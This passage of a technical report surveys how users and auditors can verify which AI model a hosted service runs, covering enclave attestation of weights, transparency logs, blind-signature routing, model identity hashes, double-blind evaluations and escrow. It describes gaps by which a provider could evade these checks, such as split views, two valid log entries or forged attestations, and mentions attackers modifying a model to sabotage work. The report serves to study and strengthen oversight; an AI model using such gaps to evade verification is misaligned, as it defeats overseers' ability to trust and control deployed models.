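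5. The user's software compares the signed measurements with the ones in a transparency log. It sends a prompt only after confirming that the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave.

These are established techniques. Android phones have used dm-verity to check their system software since 2013, and zkSecurity's *Phala dstack*, a review of another company's system, describes a start-up option that holds the hash of the operating system's disk. Tinfoil applied the same method to model weights, which are also large files that don't change while the machine is running.

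The tree joins 128 hashes at a time instead of two, because 128 hashes of 32 bytes exactly fill a block. For Kimi K2, a 554-gigabyte model with about 135 million blocks, the path from any block to the root has only four levels. The tree takes up 1/128 + 1/128² + … = 1/127 of the image's size, which matches the 0.8% extra storage Tinfoil reports.

Modelwrap stops checking the weights once they are in the graphics chips' memory, so the hardware has to protect them from then on. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the processor encrypts the enclave's main memory and the link to the graphics chips, and keeps the machine's operator from altering the enclave's contents.

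Users connect to a router, which runs in its own enclave. According to Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture*, the router's program contains a fixed list that assigns each model name to a public repository. The router looks up the latest release in that repository and forwards requests only to enclaves that match that release. Users can therefore use a public rule to determine which commitment applies to them. The router repeats its check periodically, so some users may still reach the old version for a short time after an update.

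The encrypted connection convinces the user but leaves little evidence to show anyone else. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a different design, in which the enclave hashes the weights at start-up and then signs a statement linking the model, inputs, system prompt and output. A user could use this statement to prove to a court which model gave a certain answer.

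### What it costs

Tinfoil took 13 minutes and 25 seconds to package Kimi K2, which it has to do only once per version. Loading a model for the first time from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with the checks, so a five-minute load would take nine minutes. Tinfoil expects a newer version of Linux to make these reads roughly 35% faster. After loading, Modelwrap doesn't slow the model down.

The secure hardware does slow the model down. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured the delay for Tinfoil. The graphics chips calculate at full speed, but all data passing between them and the main processor has to go through an encrypted staging area. With server software adapted to this, the secure hardware added as little as 1% to the time per token. With ordinary server software, it added about 30% on a busy machine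 and more than 100% on one handling few requests.

Yin and Wang (2026), who work for the hosting company Phala, found that the number of tokens served fell by 13–27%. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, advertises up to 98% of normal speed. The differences probably come more from the software and the workload than from the chips. Even a doubling of the time per token is small compared with Sable's proofs, which take more than 40 times as long as running the model.

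Attested hardware can also handle much larger models than proofs can. Tinfoil's *Chat models* and Phala's *All TEE Models* both list Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights, seven times as many as Llama 4 Maverick. At 4 bits each, the weights take up at least 1.4 terabytes. If packaging time grows in proportion to size, Modelwrap would need a little over half an hour to package them.

### Open and private weights

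With an open model, anyone can recompute the root. Tinfoil's *Model weights* explains that the configuration file records the model's exact version and the packing rules. A user can download that version, run Modelwrap and compare the result with the root in the file. The comparison works only if the user packs the model under the same name, because Modelwrap mixes a value derived from the name and version into the hashes (Tinfoil, *Modelwrap*, 2026).

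A service can have a matching root and still run a quantized copy of the developer's original weights. Tinfoil serves Llama 3.3 70B as an 8-bit copy and GLM-5.3 as a copy that another company compressed. It discloses both, so customers can decide whether to accept the quantization.

A company with a private model can package its own weights. To hide them from Tinfoil too, it can encrypt the disk and release the key only to an attested enclave. Its users see the root in the attestation but can't recompute it without the weights, so they learn only that the weights haven't changed. A model that was smaller than advertised, or that contained a separate rule for certain people, would still show the same root every day.

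An audit can also tell users how a private model scored on a benchmark. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running the benchmark inside one enclave and issuing a certificate that links the score to a hash of the weights. The server that later answers users loads the weights in another enclave, hashes them and adds the hash to its attestation. It can add the hash because, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains, a report can include data from the running software as well as the measurements from launch. Users who trust the server's open-source code then know they are getting the model that earned the score.

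Auditors can also examine a model's inner workings this way. In McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain tested GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, in a Tinfoil enclave and recorded the model's activations as it ran. Secure hardware made the tests 33–38% slower, mostly because the recording tools forced the main processor to send the graphics chips their instructions one at a time. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so this was a demonstration rather than an audit of a secret model.

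The same arrangement can hide the test cases from the model's owner. An auditor could then reuse them for the next version, which is unsafe if the owner sees them during the audit.

### What can still differ between users

The disk image contains the weights and the configuration files that come with them. Tinfoil's own configuration file specifies the server software, identified by hash, and the options used to start it. The processor measures the hash of this file, so Tinfoil can't secretly change the software or options for one machine. But each request also includes text and settings, which can differ.

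| What could change | What fixes it | Can it differ between users? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and the files packaged with them | Merkle root | No, except during an update |
| Server software and start-up options | Configuration file | No, except during an update |
| System prompt that an app adds to a request | Nothing | Yes |
| Reasoning effort that an app asks for | Nothing | Yes |
| Changes an app makes to the answer | Nothing | Yes |

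Suppose the lender uses one of Tinfoil's models to assess applications. The lender's software connects to the enclave and checks the attestation, while the applicant sees only the lender's website. Modelwrap protects the lender from Tinfoil, but it doesn't protect the applicant from the lender, which could add "be strict with this one" to some requests.

To protect applicants, the lender would have to run its whole decision program, including the instructions and the cut-off, in the enclave and let each applicant's browser check the attestation. Browsers can already check attestations. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar (2026) describes a health app that checks an AI service's attestation as the page loads.

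Customers can also skip the check without realizing it. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* warns that programs calling the service directly, without the company's own software, don't verify the attestation when they connect.

### Why signing the files isn't enough

Developers can also sign their model files. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, has published a standard for these signatures, which let the recipient confirm that a model came from the expected publisher and that nobody has altered it since. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends that developers also sign claims about their models, and notes that recipients must first decide whether they trust the signer. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the signature can be stored next to the model, and the recipient checks it against the signer's identity.

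For a hosted model, the provider receives the signed file, so a user who only receives answers has to trust that the provider checked the signature and then ran that file. Tinfoil adds that someone who controls the host machine could change the disk after the check. Modelwrap avoids this by checking each block as the server reads it.

A Merkle root identifies the bytes but not their publisher, so a user who wants to know whether they came from the right developer still has to trust Hugging Face or check a signature.

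*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing the weights on the graphics chips. This would avoid the delay of moving a large model back to the main processor to check it.

### Independent reviews

Most of what is known about Modelwrap comes from Tinfoil. One outside assessment is *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry run by Andrew Miller that tests attested AI services daily. It gives Tinfoil a "Stage 1" verdict because an audit found no setting under Tinfoil's control that could interfere with prompts. Several other services get "Stage 0".

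However, the registry's automated test couldn't verify any of the six Tinfoil addresses it tried. Four didn't provide the evidence it was looking for, and it couldn't connect to the other two. Those two were for models that are no longer in Tinfoil's catalog, so the test may be out of date.

The registry also records a model substitution at another attested service, NEAR AI. On 5 May 2026, a user's software requested DeepSeek-V3.1 but received a response from Qwen3.5-122B. The software detected the switch by comparing the responding model's name with the one it had requested. The service's use of secure hardware had not prevented the switch, whatever the reason for it.

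Some services attest their machines but not their models. Bednar examined Venice, which offers encrypted access to several models, and confirmed that parts of the system ran in genuine enclaves. But the measurements covered neither the weights nor the software that ran them, so they couldn't show which model was answering.

The security firm Trail of Bits found a similar gap in a system that Meta built to summarize WhatsApp messages. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe. In one, the system loaded configuration files after the measurement, so an insider could have changed the software's behavior without invalidating the attestation. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

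Trail of Bits engineers also went through Tinfoil's code in a webinar, *Top TEE bugs you should fix before your audit*, guided by a Tinfoil employee. This was useful scrutiny but not a full audit. Tinfoil has since reduced the code that reviewers need to check. In October 2026, it announced that it had replaced a million lines of start-up firmware with 300 lines of assembly code.

### The chip maker and the building

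Even perfect software wouldn't help if somebody could forge the processor's report. Tinfoil (2025) lists trust in the hardware manufacturer among the assumptions it can't remove. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) says that the company providing the machines must guarantee that the hardware's signing key hasn't leaked. With a leaked key, a provider could claim to be running the committed model while running any other.

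Bednar thinks a chip maker is unlikely to help a small hosting company cheat, because discovery would destroy the chip maker's reputation. This argument is good when the host is a company like Tinfoil, but weaker if the request to cheat comes from a government or one of the chip maker's largest customers.

Researchers have published physical attacks that defeat the protections of current AMD and Intel processors. The makers say their products don't fully cover this threat. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks, and Trail of Bits says that AMD's threat model doesn't fully protect against advanced ones. Tinfoil responds that the known attacks generally require physical access and significant resources. It also installs security updates as they become available, and its users' software can refuse machines with firmware known to be vulnerable. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog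 whose author supports the technology, notes that the list of vulnerabilities grows every year.

How much this matters depends on who controls the building. Tinfoil uses machines from cloud companies, so its staff would probably need a cloud company's help to tamper with one. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* distinguishes between a machine in a Google data center and a network that anyone can join with their own hardware. Its author would not yet trust such a network with a billion dollars.

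If a large AI developer runs its models in its own data centers, its users rely on hardware controlled by the company they want to check. Meta faced this problem with WhatsApp, and Trail of Bits reports that Meta had to add controls on which processors users' software would trust. Meta also began publishing the identities of its approved machines in an outside log, which makes it harder to use a processor that someone has tampered with. But Meta still controls the buildings where the approved machines are kept, so users also need some assurance about who can physically access the processors.

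## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: a public log that shows every user the same software

An attested server can prove which software it runs, but the user still has to know which software to expect. A provider can therefore create a split view by giving Alice's phone one expected measurement and Bob's phone another, so that both checks succeed.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs AI models that are too large for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple built it to protect privacy, not to guarantee one model for everyone, but two of its parts also help with uniformity. Every device checks servers against the same public transparency log of server software, and a routing system hides who sent each request.

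### How a log exposes a split view

The best-known transparency logs belong to Certificate Transparency, a system for publicly recording website certificates. A certificate tells a browser which key belongs to a website. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and created a false one for Google's sites. People in Iran received it while most of the world still got the real one, so few people could notice. Chrome and Safari now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises from public logs to record it. A site's owner can search those logs for certificates they never requested.

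Each log is a Merkle tree like the one for model weights, but built from certificates instead of file blocks. The operator regularly signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. This *signed tree head* commits the operator to everything in the log so far.

An *inclusion proof* gives the hashes on the path from an entry to the root. A tree with a million entries has 20 levels (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), so the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For a billion entries, the proof is only 960 bytes.

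A *consistency proof* shows that nobody has changed the older part of the log. Suppose the log had four entries when Alice last looked, and she kept its root, H(h₁₂, h₃₄). The log now has six entries, and its root is H(H(h₁₂, h₃₄), h₅₆). The operator sends Alice h₅₆. She hashes the old root together with h₅₆ and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had altered or removed any of the first four entries, the two would not match.

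The operator could still keep two logs, putting model A's commitment in fifth place in the log it shows Alice and model B's in the same place in the log it shows Bob. Both would receive valid proofs. But if they compared tree heads, they would find two different roots for logs of the same size, both signed by the operator, and they could publish the pair as evidence of fraud. If their heads came from different times, they could ask for a consistency proof, which the operator couldn't produce. The operator can't merge the two logs later, so it would have to keep Alice and Bob from ever comparing heads.

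Exchanging heads in this way is called gossip. Outside witnesses can also guard against conflicting heads by signing a head only if it is consistent with the last one they signed. If phones require signatures from three of five witnesses, two conflicting heads need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both.

### What a device checks before it sends a request

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced the system, describes a check that happens before any personal data leaves the device:

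1. Apple records the measurements of each release of its server software in an append-only log.
2. When a task needs the cloud, the device prepares a request with the prompt, the model it wants and the settings.
3. A load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, proposes a small group of them. Each server supplies an attestation of the software it is running.
4. The device compares each attestation with the log. It encrypts the key to the request only for servers whose software matches an entry.
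5. One of those servers decrypts the request, answers it and deletes the data.

Apple therefore can't quietly run an unlogged version for one person, because that person's device would refuse to send the request.

Apple also promised to publish the software images themselves, but it may wait up to 90 days after the log entry. A release could serve users for nearly that long before outsiders can examine it. The log entry still commits Apple to a specific image from the start, so Apple can't later publish a harmless one in its place.

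Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers verify the log's consistency, download each release and run it on a Mac. Apple offers $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to run unattested code on the servers, which would bypass the log. Because Apple runs the log, it could show different versions to different people. To detect such a split view, researchers in different places would have to compare the tree heads they receive.

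Apple also writes the on-device software that performs the check. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered that software on a Mac and an iPhone. They confirmed that both devices use the published protocol, but found several deviations in how the software handles access tokens.

### Two releases in the same log

A device accepts any release in the log, so two users can pass the check while their servers run different software. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the rule as

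accept = (the attestation is valid) and (the measurement is in the log)

Husain and Nguyen studied a feature that sends raw photographs to PCC to certify them as genuine. In a simulation of the system, they put two programs in a test log and gave both the same 27 photographs. Both programs passed the check and returned identical pictures. But one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data per photograph, from which Husain and Nguyen could reconstruct a small version of the image almost perfectly.

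They did not test Apple's servers and do not claim that Apple keeps such data. Their result is about the rule, which would also accept two programs that run different language models. Anyone could see both programs in the log, but two entries wouldn't necessarily be suspicious, because a service often runs an old and a new release side by side during an update. A public rule accepting only the newest entry would help, but it would need an exception for the changeover.

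### Requests that Apple can't steer

Apple's second safeguard makes it hard to choose who gets which release. Apple calls this non-targetability, meaning that an attacker who controls a few servers should be unable to direct a particular person's requests to them. The load balancer doesn't learn who is asking, because a relay run by another company hides the device's internet address and the unencrypted part of the request contains little beyond what the balancer needs to find the right model.

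Apple still has to confirm that each request comes from a device allowed to use the service. It does this with RSA blind signatures, which let it sign a token without seeing it. In this example with small numbers, Apple's public key is the pair 33 and 3, its secret key is 7, and every result is the remainder after division by 33.

1. The device picks a token, 5, and a random blinding number, 2. It sends Apple 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7.
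2. Apple signs this by calculating 7⁷, which leaves 28.
3. The device divides 28 by its blinding number and gets 14, which is Apple's signature on the token 5.
4. Later, the device presents 5 and 14. Anyone can check the signature by calculating 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5.

Apple saw 7 and 28 when it signed, and sees 5 and 14 when the device uses the token. It can't connect the two pairs without the blinding number. Real keys are hundreds of digits long. According to Dittmar and colleagues, PCC uses this method twice. An identified device first gets a long-lived token, then exchanges it through the relay for a batch of single-use tokens.

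In the audits described earlier, a provider could give one person model B and every auditor model A. Non-targetability addresses this weakness. Suppose Apple wanted each of Alice's requests to have a 10% chance of reaching a server with B. If it can't recognize her requests, it has to let B answer about 10% of everyone's requests. An auditor who sent 50 requests would then have a 99.5% chance of reaching B at least once. The attestation would reveal B if it came with a different release, but if only the weights differed, the auditor might have to compare answers statistically.

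This protection has limits. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a 2024 commentary on Apple's announcement, notes that Apple can strip personal information from the metadata but not from the text that the model reads. A request to summarize an email may well contain the user's name. The server software could choose a model based on that name, although the code for this would be in a published release, where researchers might find it.

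The server may also be able to recognize a returning device. Dittmar and colleagues found that each single-use token comes with an extra number that ties it to the long-lived token:

token number = SHA256(long-lived token, extra number)

Anyone who has all three values can confirm that two requests came from the same device. Only the server that processes the request receives them all, and they don't reveal the owner's name. But a program on that server could use them to recognize one device and give it a different model from everyone else's every time.

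The device names the model in its request, so Apple could also alter the software on Alice's phone to request a different one. Hiding her identity from the load balancer would not prevent this.

### The log covers code, but does it cover the model?

In its 2024 post, Apple promises to log the measurements of "all code running on PCC". It makes a weaker promise about models, which is that they have the same integrity protection as the code. This protection is based on the Signed System Volume, which Macs use to detect changes to their system files. A server with this protection rejects a model altered since Apple signed it, but would accept two different models if Apple had signed both.

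The same uncertainty applies to adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialize a model for a task. Dittmar and colleagues found that requests include the names of a model and an adapter. One model was called "instruct_server_v1.base". These names don't commit Apple to particular weights, because Apple could change the weights and keep the same name.

Apple's security guide for PCC has a chapter called "Runtime Configuration and Assets", according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents. The site's summary mentions settings and "cloud-distributed assets" that manage a running server's behavior, but it doesn't specify whether these assets include model weights. If they do, and if the log doesn't include the weights' hashes, Apple could change the model without a new log entry. Researchers can't find out by running a release on their own Macs, because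 Apple supplies demonstration models for that purpose.

Apple's promises therefore support the claim that every request goes to a server whose code is on one public list, but they do not establish that every user gets the same weights. To guarantee the same weights, Apple would have to tie them to the attestation (as Modelwrap does), log their hashes, and publish a rule that determines which hash applies to each kind of request.

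Outside tests provide a little more evidence. Dittmar and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on PCC from December 2025 to early March 2026. They repeated selected requests and got the same results, so the model they were using had probably not changed. But they used their own devices, so the results can't show whether people elsewhere got the same model.

Dittmar and colleagues got noticeably lower scores than Apple on one benchmark when they used the prompting method Apple had described in 2024. This could be because Apple runs a slightly different model in PCC from the one it tested, but they thought differences in configuration were more likely the main cause.

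Few people could repeat these tests. PCC had no public interface for such queries, so the researchers had to turn off two of the Mac's security features to send their own prompts. Each long-lived token allowed about 1,000 requests a day, but as few as 400 consecutive requests in a day could get it suspended for one to two months. The researchers got around the limits by collecting tokens from several devices.

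### Google's data centers and NVIDIA's chips

At first, PCC ran only on Apple's own hardware. Apple designed the processors, controlled the servers, approved the software and kept the log. Trail of Bits warned in 2024 that attestation would give users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owned the attestation keys.

Apple responded mainly by making its hardware process harder to abuse. It photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the server, and several teams check the server again at the data center while an outside observer monitors them. Apple (2026) published a report in which Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over this provisioning system. The report covers May 2025 to April 2026. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), a paper by two Google employees, points out that the examination doesn't cover how the AI service behaves.

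In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the most demanding tasks would run in Google's data centers. The servers use Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. Apple had also worked with Google to build its new models, using technology from the Gemini family.

The move reduces Apple's control over the evidence. If compromising a component could leak user data, its software attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a forger would need to defeat both. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google machines in the system, so a server with unknown hardware should be easy to spot.

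Husain and Nguyen note that users now have to trust more vendors, firmware and supply chains. Requiring two signatures makes a false attestation harder to produce, but a flaw in any one of several components might still expose a user's data.

Apple still chooses the software that runs on the new hardware. Its devices accept only software that Apple has approved, so Apple could approve two releases and log both. Apple also said the Google servers would get the full set of protections gradually during the summer preview, so people who used them early did not yet have all of them.

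### Published programs without reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the source code gets the same bytes as the developer. Outsiders can then read the source, compile it and compare the hash with the one in the log. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on services that forward requests to language models, says a verifier should accept a server only if its measurement passes this test.

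PCC doesn't meet that standard. Dittmar and colleagues criticize Apple for releasing only part of the source code, without reproducible builds. The programs also lack symbols, the function and variable names that make a compiled program easier to understand. flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a blog post about the expansion to Google, argues that nobody outside Apple can therefore confirm that the servers run the published source.

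Apple relies instead on the compiled programs. It publishes the image of every production release, and researchers can check it against the log. It publishes source code only for certain security-critical components, and describes it as an additional aid. This answers part of the criticism, because researchers can examine the exact program that runs, but they have to work out what it does from machine code.

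In the published source, a server checks the signature on the long-lived token. Dittmar and colleagues found that the servers accepted tokens whose signatures the researchers had overwritten with zeros. The check seemed to be present but inactive. A reproducible build might not have exposed this either, if Apple had turned off the check through a setting instead of in the code.

The lack of reproducible builds is a smaller problem for uniformity than for privacy. If Alice's and Bob's servers have the same measurement, they run the same program, whether or not anyone can rebuild it. But that program might choose between models based on the text of a request, and researchers are more likely to find such a rule in readable source code.

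Google Cloud's servers may be somewhat easier to inspect. Google Cloud describes the software that hosts PCC there as open source and jointly engineered with Apple. Apple has promised to publish all the programs that run on these servers and to give some researchers access to live servers.

### How Meta's and Google's systems compare

Meta and Google have built similar services. Meta's Private Processing is the WhatsApp system that Trail of Bits audited before its launch. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features on phones. The table compares Apple's 2024 design, Google's system as of November 2025 and Meta's as of October 2026.

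| System | What the log covers | Who keeps the log | Who has examined the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute | All code; no explicit promise to log models | Apple | Dittmar and colleagues (mainly the device software), Ernst & Young (provisioning) |
| Private Processing | Code, models, system prompts, approved machines and withdrawn versions | Cloudflare | Trail of Bits |
| Private AI Compute | Application programs; possibly not all configuration | Google | NCC Group |

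Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the widest coverage. Meta sends Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, a hash of each language model and of each system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives. Modelwrap does not cover these instructions. Servers load a model or prompt only after checking it against signed evidence from the log. Meta releases the programs to eligible researchers but keeps the models and prompts private, so outsiders can learn that a prompt has changed but cannot read it.

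WhatsApp has Cloudflare's public key built in and rejects servers whose software lacks a valid Cloudflare signature. It checks the server that coordinates the request, which in turn checks the servers that run the models. Meta can't create a split view alone because it would need Cloudflare to sign both versions.

However, Cloudflare's log is a simple list, not a Merkle tree, so it can't provide the consistency proofs described above. Users have to trust Cloudflare not to sign an entry and then hide it from everyone else. The structure of Apple's log makes tampering detectable, but unlike Cloudflare's, the log is kept by the company that users want to check.

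Meta's rule for accepting models has the same gap as Apple's rule for software. A model is valid if it is in the log, hasn't expired and isn't on the list of withdrawn versions. Model entries last for months, so two versions can be valid at once. The system also combines several models to answer some requests, so a second entry in the log wouldn't look unusual. Like Apple, Meta uses anonymous tokens and an outside relay to make it hard to send a chosen person one of the versions.

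flyingpenguin uses the Trail of Bits audit, which found gaps in what Meta's servers measured, as evidence against Apple's expansion, on the grounds that Trail of Bits examined "the same stack". The two systems both use NVIDIA's graphics chips, but Meta's main processors come from AMD and Apple's new servers use Intel's. They also run different software. The audit is a good reason to look for similar mistakes in PCC but doesn't show that PCC has them.

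Google relies more on its own internal checks than Apple does. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says Google will publish hashes of the application programs in a ledger before they handle any requests. But a phone encrypts its request with a fixed public key without looking up the server's software in that ledger, and Google's internal systems control which servers may use the matching private key.

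The security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's system between April and September 2025 and preparing a public summary. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) reports 11 findings, none rated above medium risk. The reviewers concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee but not against a decision by Google as a whole. Google could issue a false authorization to a modified server, and the phone would accept it. Google could use the same power to run a different model on some servers.

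At the time, only Google and auditors with access to its internal systems could check whether the right programs were running. Anderson and colleagues also weren't sure that the log included every configuration package that might affect security. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

The review also found a small flaw in how Google identified the keys used to approve software. Google joined several fields with spaces and hashed the result, so the fields "alice bob" and "charlie" gave the same hash as "alice" and "bob charlie". Anderson and colleagues expected little practical harm, but the same mistake in a model commitment would let a provider open the commitment in two ways without breaking the hash function.

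Google also hides users' addresses through relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly. Anderson and colleagues found that timing could undo this protection. If only one person asked for a token during a short period and a single request arrived just afterward, Google could guess who had sent it. Google replied that the system has too many users at once for this to work well. A relay company could also identify users if it cooperated with Google, for example under a court order.

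## Proposals to give frontier models a public identity

Apple, Google and Meta publish hashes of at least some of the software in their private clouds. But most people reach frontier models, the most capable ones available, through ordinary apps and APIs that identify a model only by name. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that nothing in the exchange proves that the advertised model produced the answer.

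A proposal from 2026 would turn the name into an identity that outsiders can check. It has three parts:

1. The company puts a hash of each deployed version into the model's name. It also makes the calculations repeatable, so anyone who has that version can reproduce its answers.
2. It runs its published safety tests inside attested hardware and keeps a permanent record of the complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and the attestation.
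3. It places an identical copy of the deployed system in escrow, where a third party holds it until a date or event that the company fixed in advance. After that, anyone can check the hash and the transcripts.

Until the copy opens, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model produced particular answers, though proving every answer would still be expensive.

### What a hash in the name would change

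Customers would notice updates without running tests. Changing a single weight would change the hash, and therefore the model's name. A program that requested the old name would get either the old version or an error. For customers who choose a model by its full name, this would largely satisfy the requirement that providers declare changes.

A model's hash wouldn't let users check each answer, because a provider can put model A's hash on an answer from model B. The blogger meawoppl (2026) argues in *Sign Your Outputs* that every major developer could already sign its answers, and that a signed answer is a receipt proving that a specific model produced it. But a signature proves only that the company vouched for the answer and the model's name, and a dishonest company can sign a false name. The receipt would still be useful to someone who later discovered the false name, because the company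 couldn't deny having signed it.

Sharif has proposed a specification that would tie each signing key to a particular running copy of a model. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit for discussion, not an adopted standard. The link between key and model would also need something like attestation, because otherwise a company could install model A's key on the server that runs model B.

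A split view would still be possible unless the company had to publish every name in a log that everyone can see.

The hash identifies only the components included in it. The proposal compares it to a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components with a hash for each. For a model, the list could include the weights, the server software, the standing instructions and the filters. If the company adjusted a filter every day, the combined hash would give the model a new name each day. Publishing the separate hashes as well would let customers see that only the filter had changed.

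### Safety tests in a sealed machine

Google has tried part of the second step. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced the pilot in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). Its purpose was to let outsiders test a secret model with secret questions, so that Google couldn't train on the questions and the testers couldn't copy the model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

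1. One side starts a secure enclave. Its only special power is that it can switch the enclave off.
2. Both sides ask the enclave for a signed hash of its software and compare it with the expected one.
3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads the test questions and the code that scores the answers.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
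5. It then runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides have agreed on.

The code may contain trade secrets, so the system lets each side black out parts of it. The blacked-out parts may call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This works in principle because a secret model consists of ordinary operations, such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers, and the secret is in how the developer arranged them.

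The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, on a single graphics chip. They used questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, which no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied a second private set of questions about harmful content in a local context. A 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

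The pilot fell short of the design in several ways. Rebuilding Gemini entirely from open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators couldn't inspect or restrict all of its code. AVERI, the research institute that ran the AILuminate test, knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Isaac and colleagues say Google could not see the test questions, but the evidence for this depends partly on trusting Google.

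The pilot also didn't use matching hashes to tie the tested weights to the model that Google's customers use.

Publishing a complete transcript reveals the secret questions in it, so they can't be reused. The company could instead publish a hash of each transcript and let an auditor read the original. The record also has to list every attempt, because even a complete transcript of a successful run would not reveal earlier failures.

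The record should also identify the test software. According to *Attestable Audits* (2025), measuring the enclave's base image makes it possible to revoke results after someone finds a vulnerability in that image.

Trask and colleagues expect legal agreements and code review to be the slowest part. They estimate that the computing overhead will be less than 5%. Larger models will also need groups of enclaves that work together over encrypted connections.

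### A copy that opens later

Users could check individual answers, but only once the escrowed copy opens. A user would need to have saved the question, the signed answer, and all the settings and random numbers used to produce it. The user, or a university with enough graphics chips, could then run the question again. If the result differs, the signature shows that the company attached the wrong name to the answer. If the company had used a substitute for 10% of requests, a user who saved 20 answers would have an 88% chance of having at least one from the substitute.

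This works like the airport search, where travelers could check the day's draw in the evening, but the wait could be much longer. A borrower who learned about a swap two years later would have evidence for a complaint, but the loan would be long settled. The method also requires repeatable calculations, which most providers don't offer today.

An escrow agent can hash the copy of the weights when it arrives, so the company can't deposit an empty file or claim years later to have lost the model. The copy would also survive the model's retirement. Once a company shuts down an old version, outsiders can no longer query it, and without the weights they can't test what it did.

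The opening date is harder to settle. The proposal is to open the copy once public models exceed it on every risk people are tracking, so that releasing it adds no new danger. But someone has to decide when that has happened, and the company has a commercial reason to argue that it hasn't. A fixed date would be easier to enforce, but the model might still be dangerous when that date arrives.

Keeping a second copy of the weights also increases the risk of theft. The company could encrypt the copy and split the key among five institutions, so that any three could open it together. At least three would then have to be dishonest or careless for the weights to leak early.

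### Anthropic's promise of provable inference

In April 2026, Anthropic promised a prototype of "provable inference" by 30 September. *Previous goals* (2026) defines this as a way to sign a model's outputs so that people can attribute them to a specific set of weights. Anthropic's stated reason was the risk that sophisticated attackers might get into its systems and modify a model after training, to sabotage the company's work or make the model serve the attackers' goals.

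On 19 October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reported that the company had broadly achieved the full goal. The prototype runs on the systems that produce real answers and checks that those answers come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which caught "one extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". The company now calls the project "inference verification". It wants high assurance that nobody has tampered with the stream of tokens, and believes formal proofs are only one way to get it.

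The prototype protects Anthropic from someone who changes its models. Users still have to trust Anthropic, because the company announced signatures only for internal traffic and holds the evidence itself. FlashProve could eventually give outsiders proofs that don't require trusting the company, but its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, not on Claude.

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met at AViD, a workshop on verifying AI development hosted by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. In its summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI describes proving which version of a model is running as technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Such proof would let an auditor check whether a company still runs the version that third parties evaluated.

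The summary is more cautious about each method. When it was written, secure hardware was typically impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. That limit may be easing, since Tinfoil now offers a model of at least 1.4 terabytes. Real-time zero-knowledge proofs for frontier models looked increasingly plausible "in coming years".

Another option is recomputation, in which someone with the same weights repeats a sample of logged requests and compares the answers. Rounding differences make this difficult. Many large models also send each token to only a few specialized parts of the network, and the choice can vary between runs. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that overcomes these problems.

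Recomputation would suit escrow, because whoever holds the sealed copy could check answers before the copy is unsealed. But a company could leave swapped answers out of the log. Users with signed answers could guard against this by checking that those answers appear in the log.

Participants also discussed sensors that measure a data center's power consumption. These might show whether the chips are training a model or answering questions, but are unlikely to distinguish two versions of the same model.

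### What developers offer now

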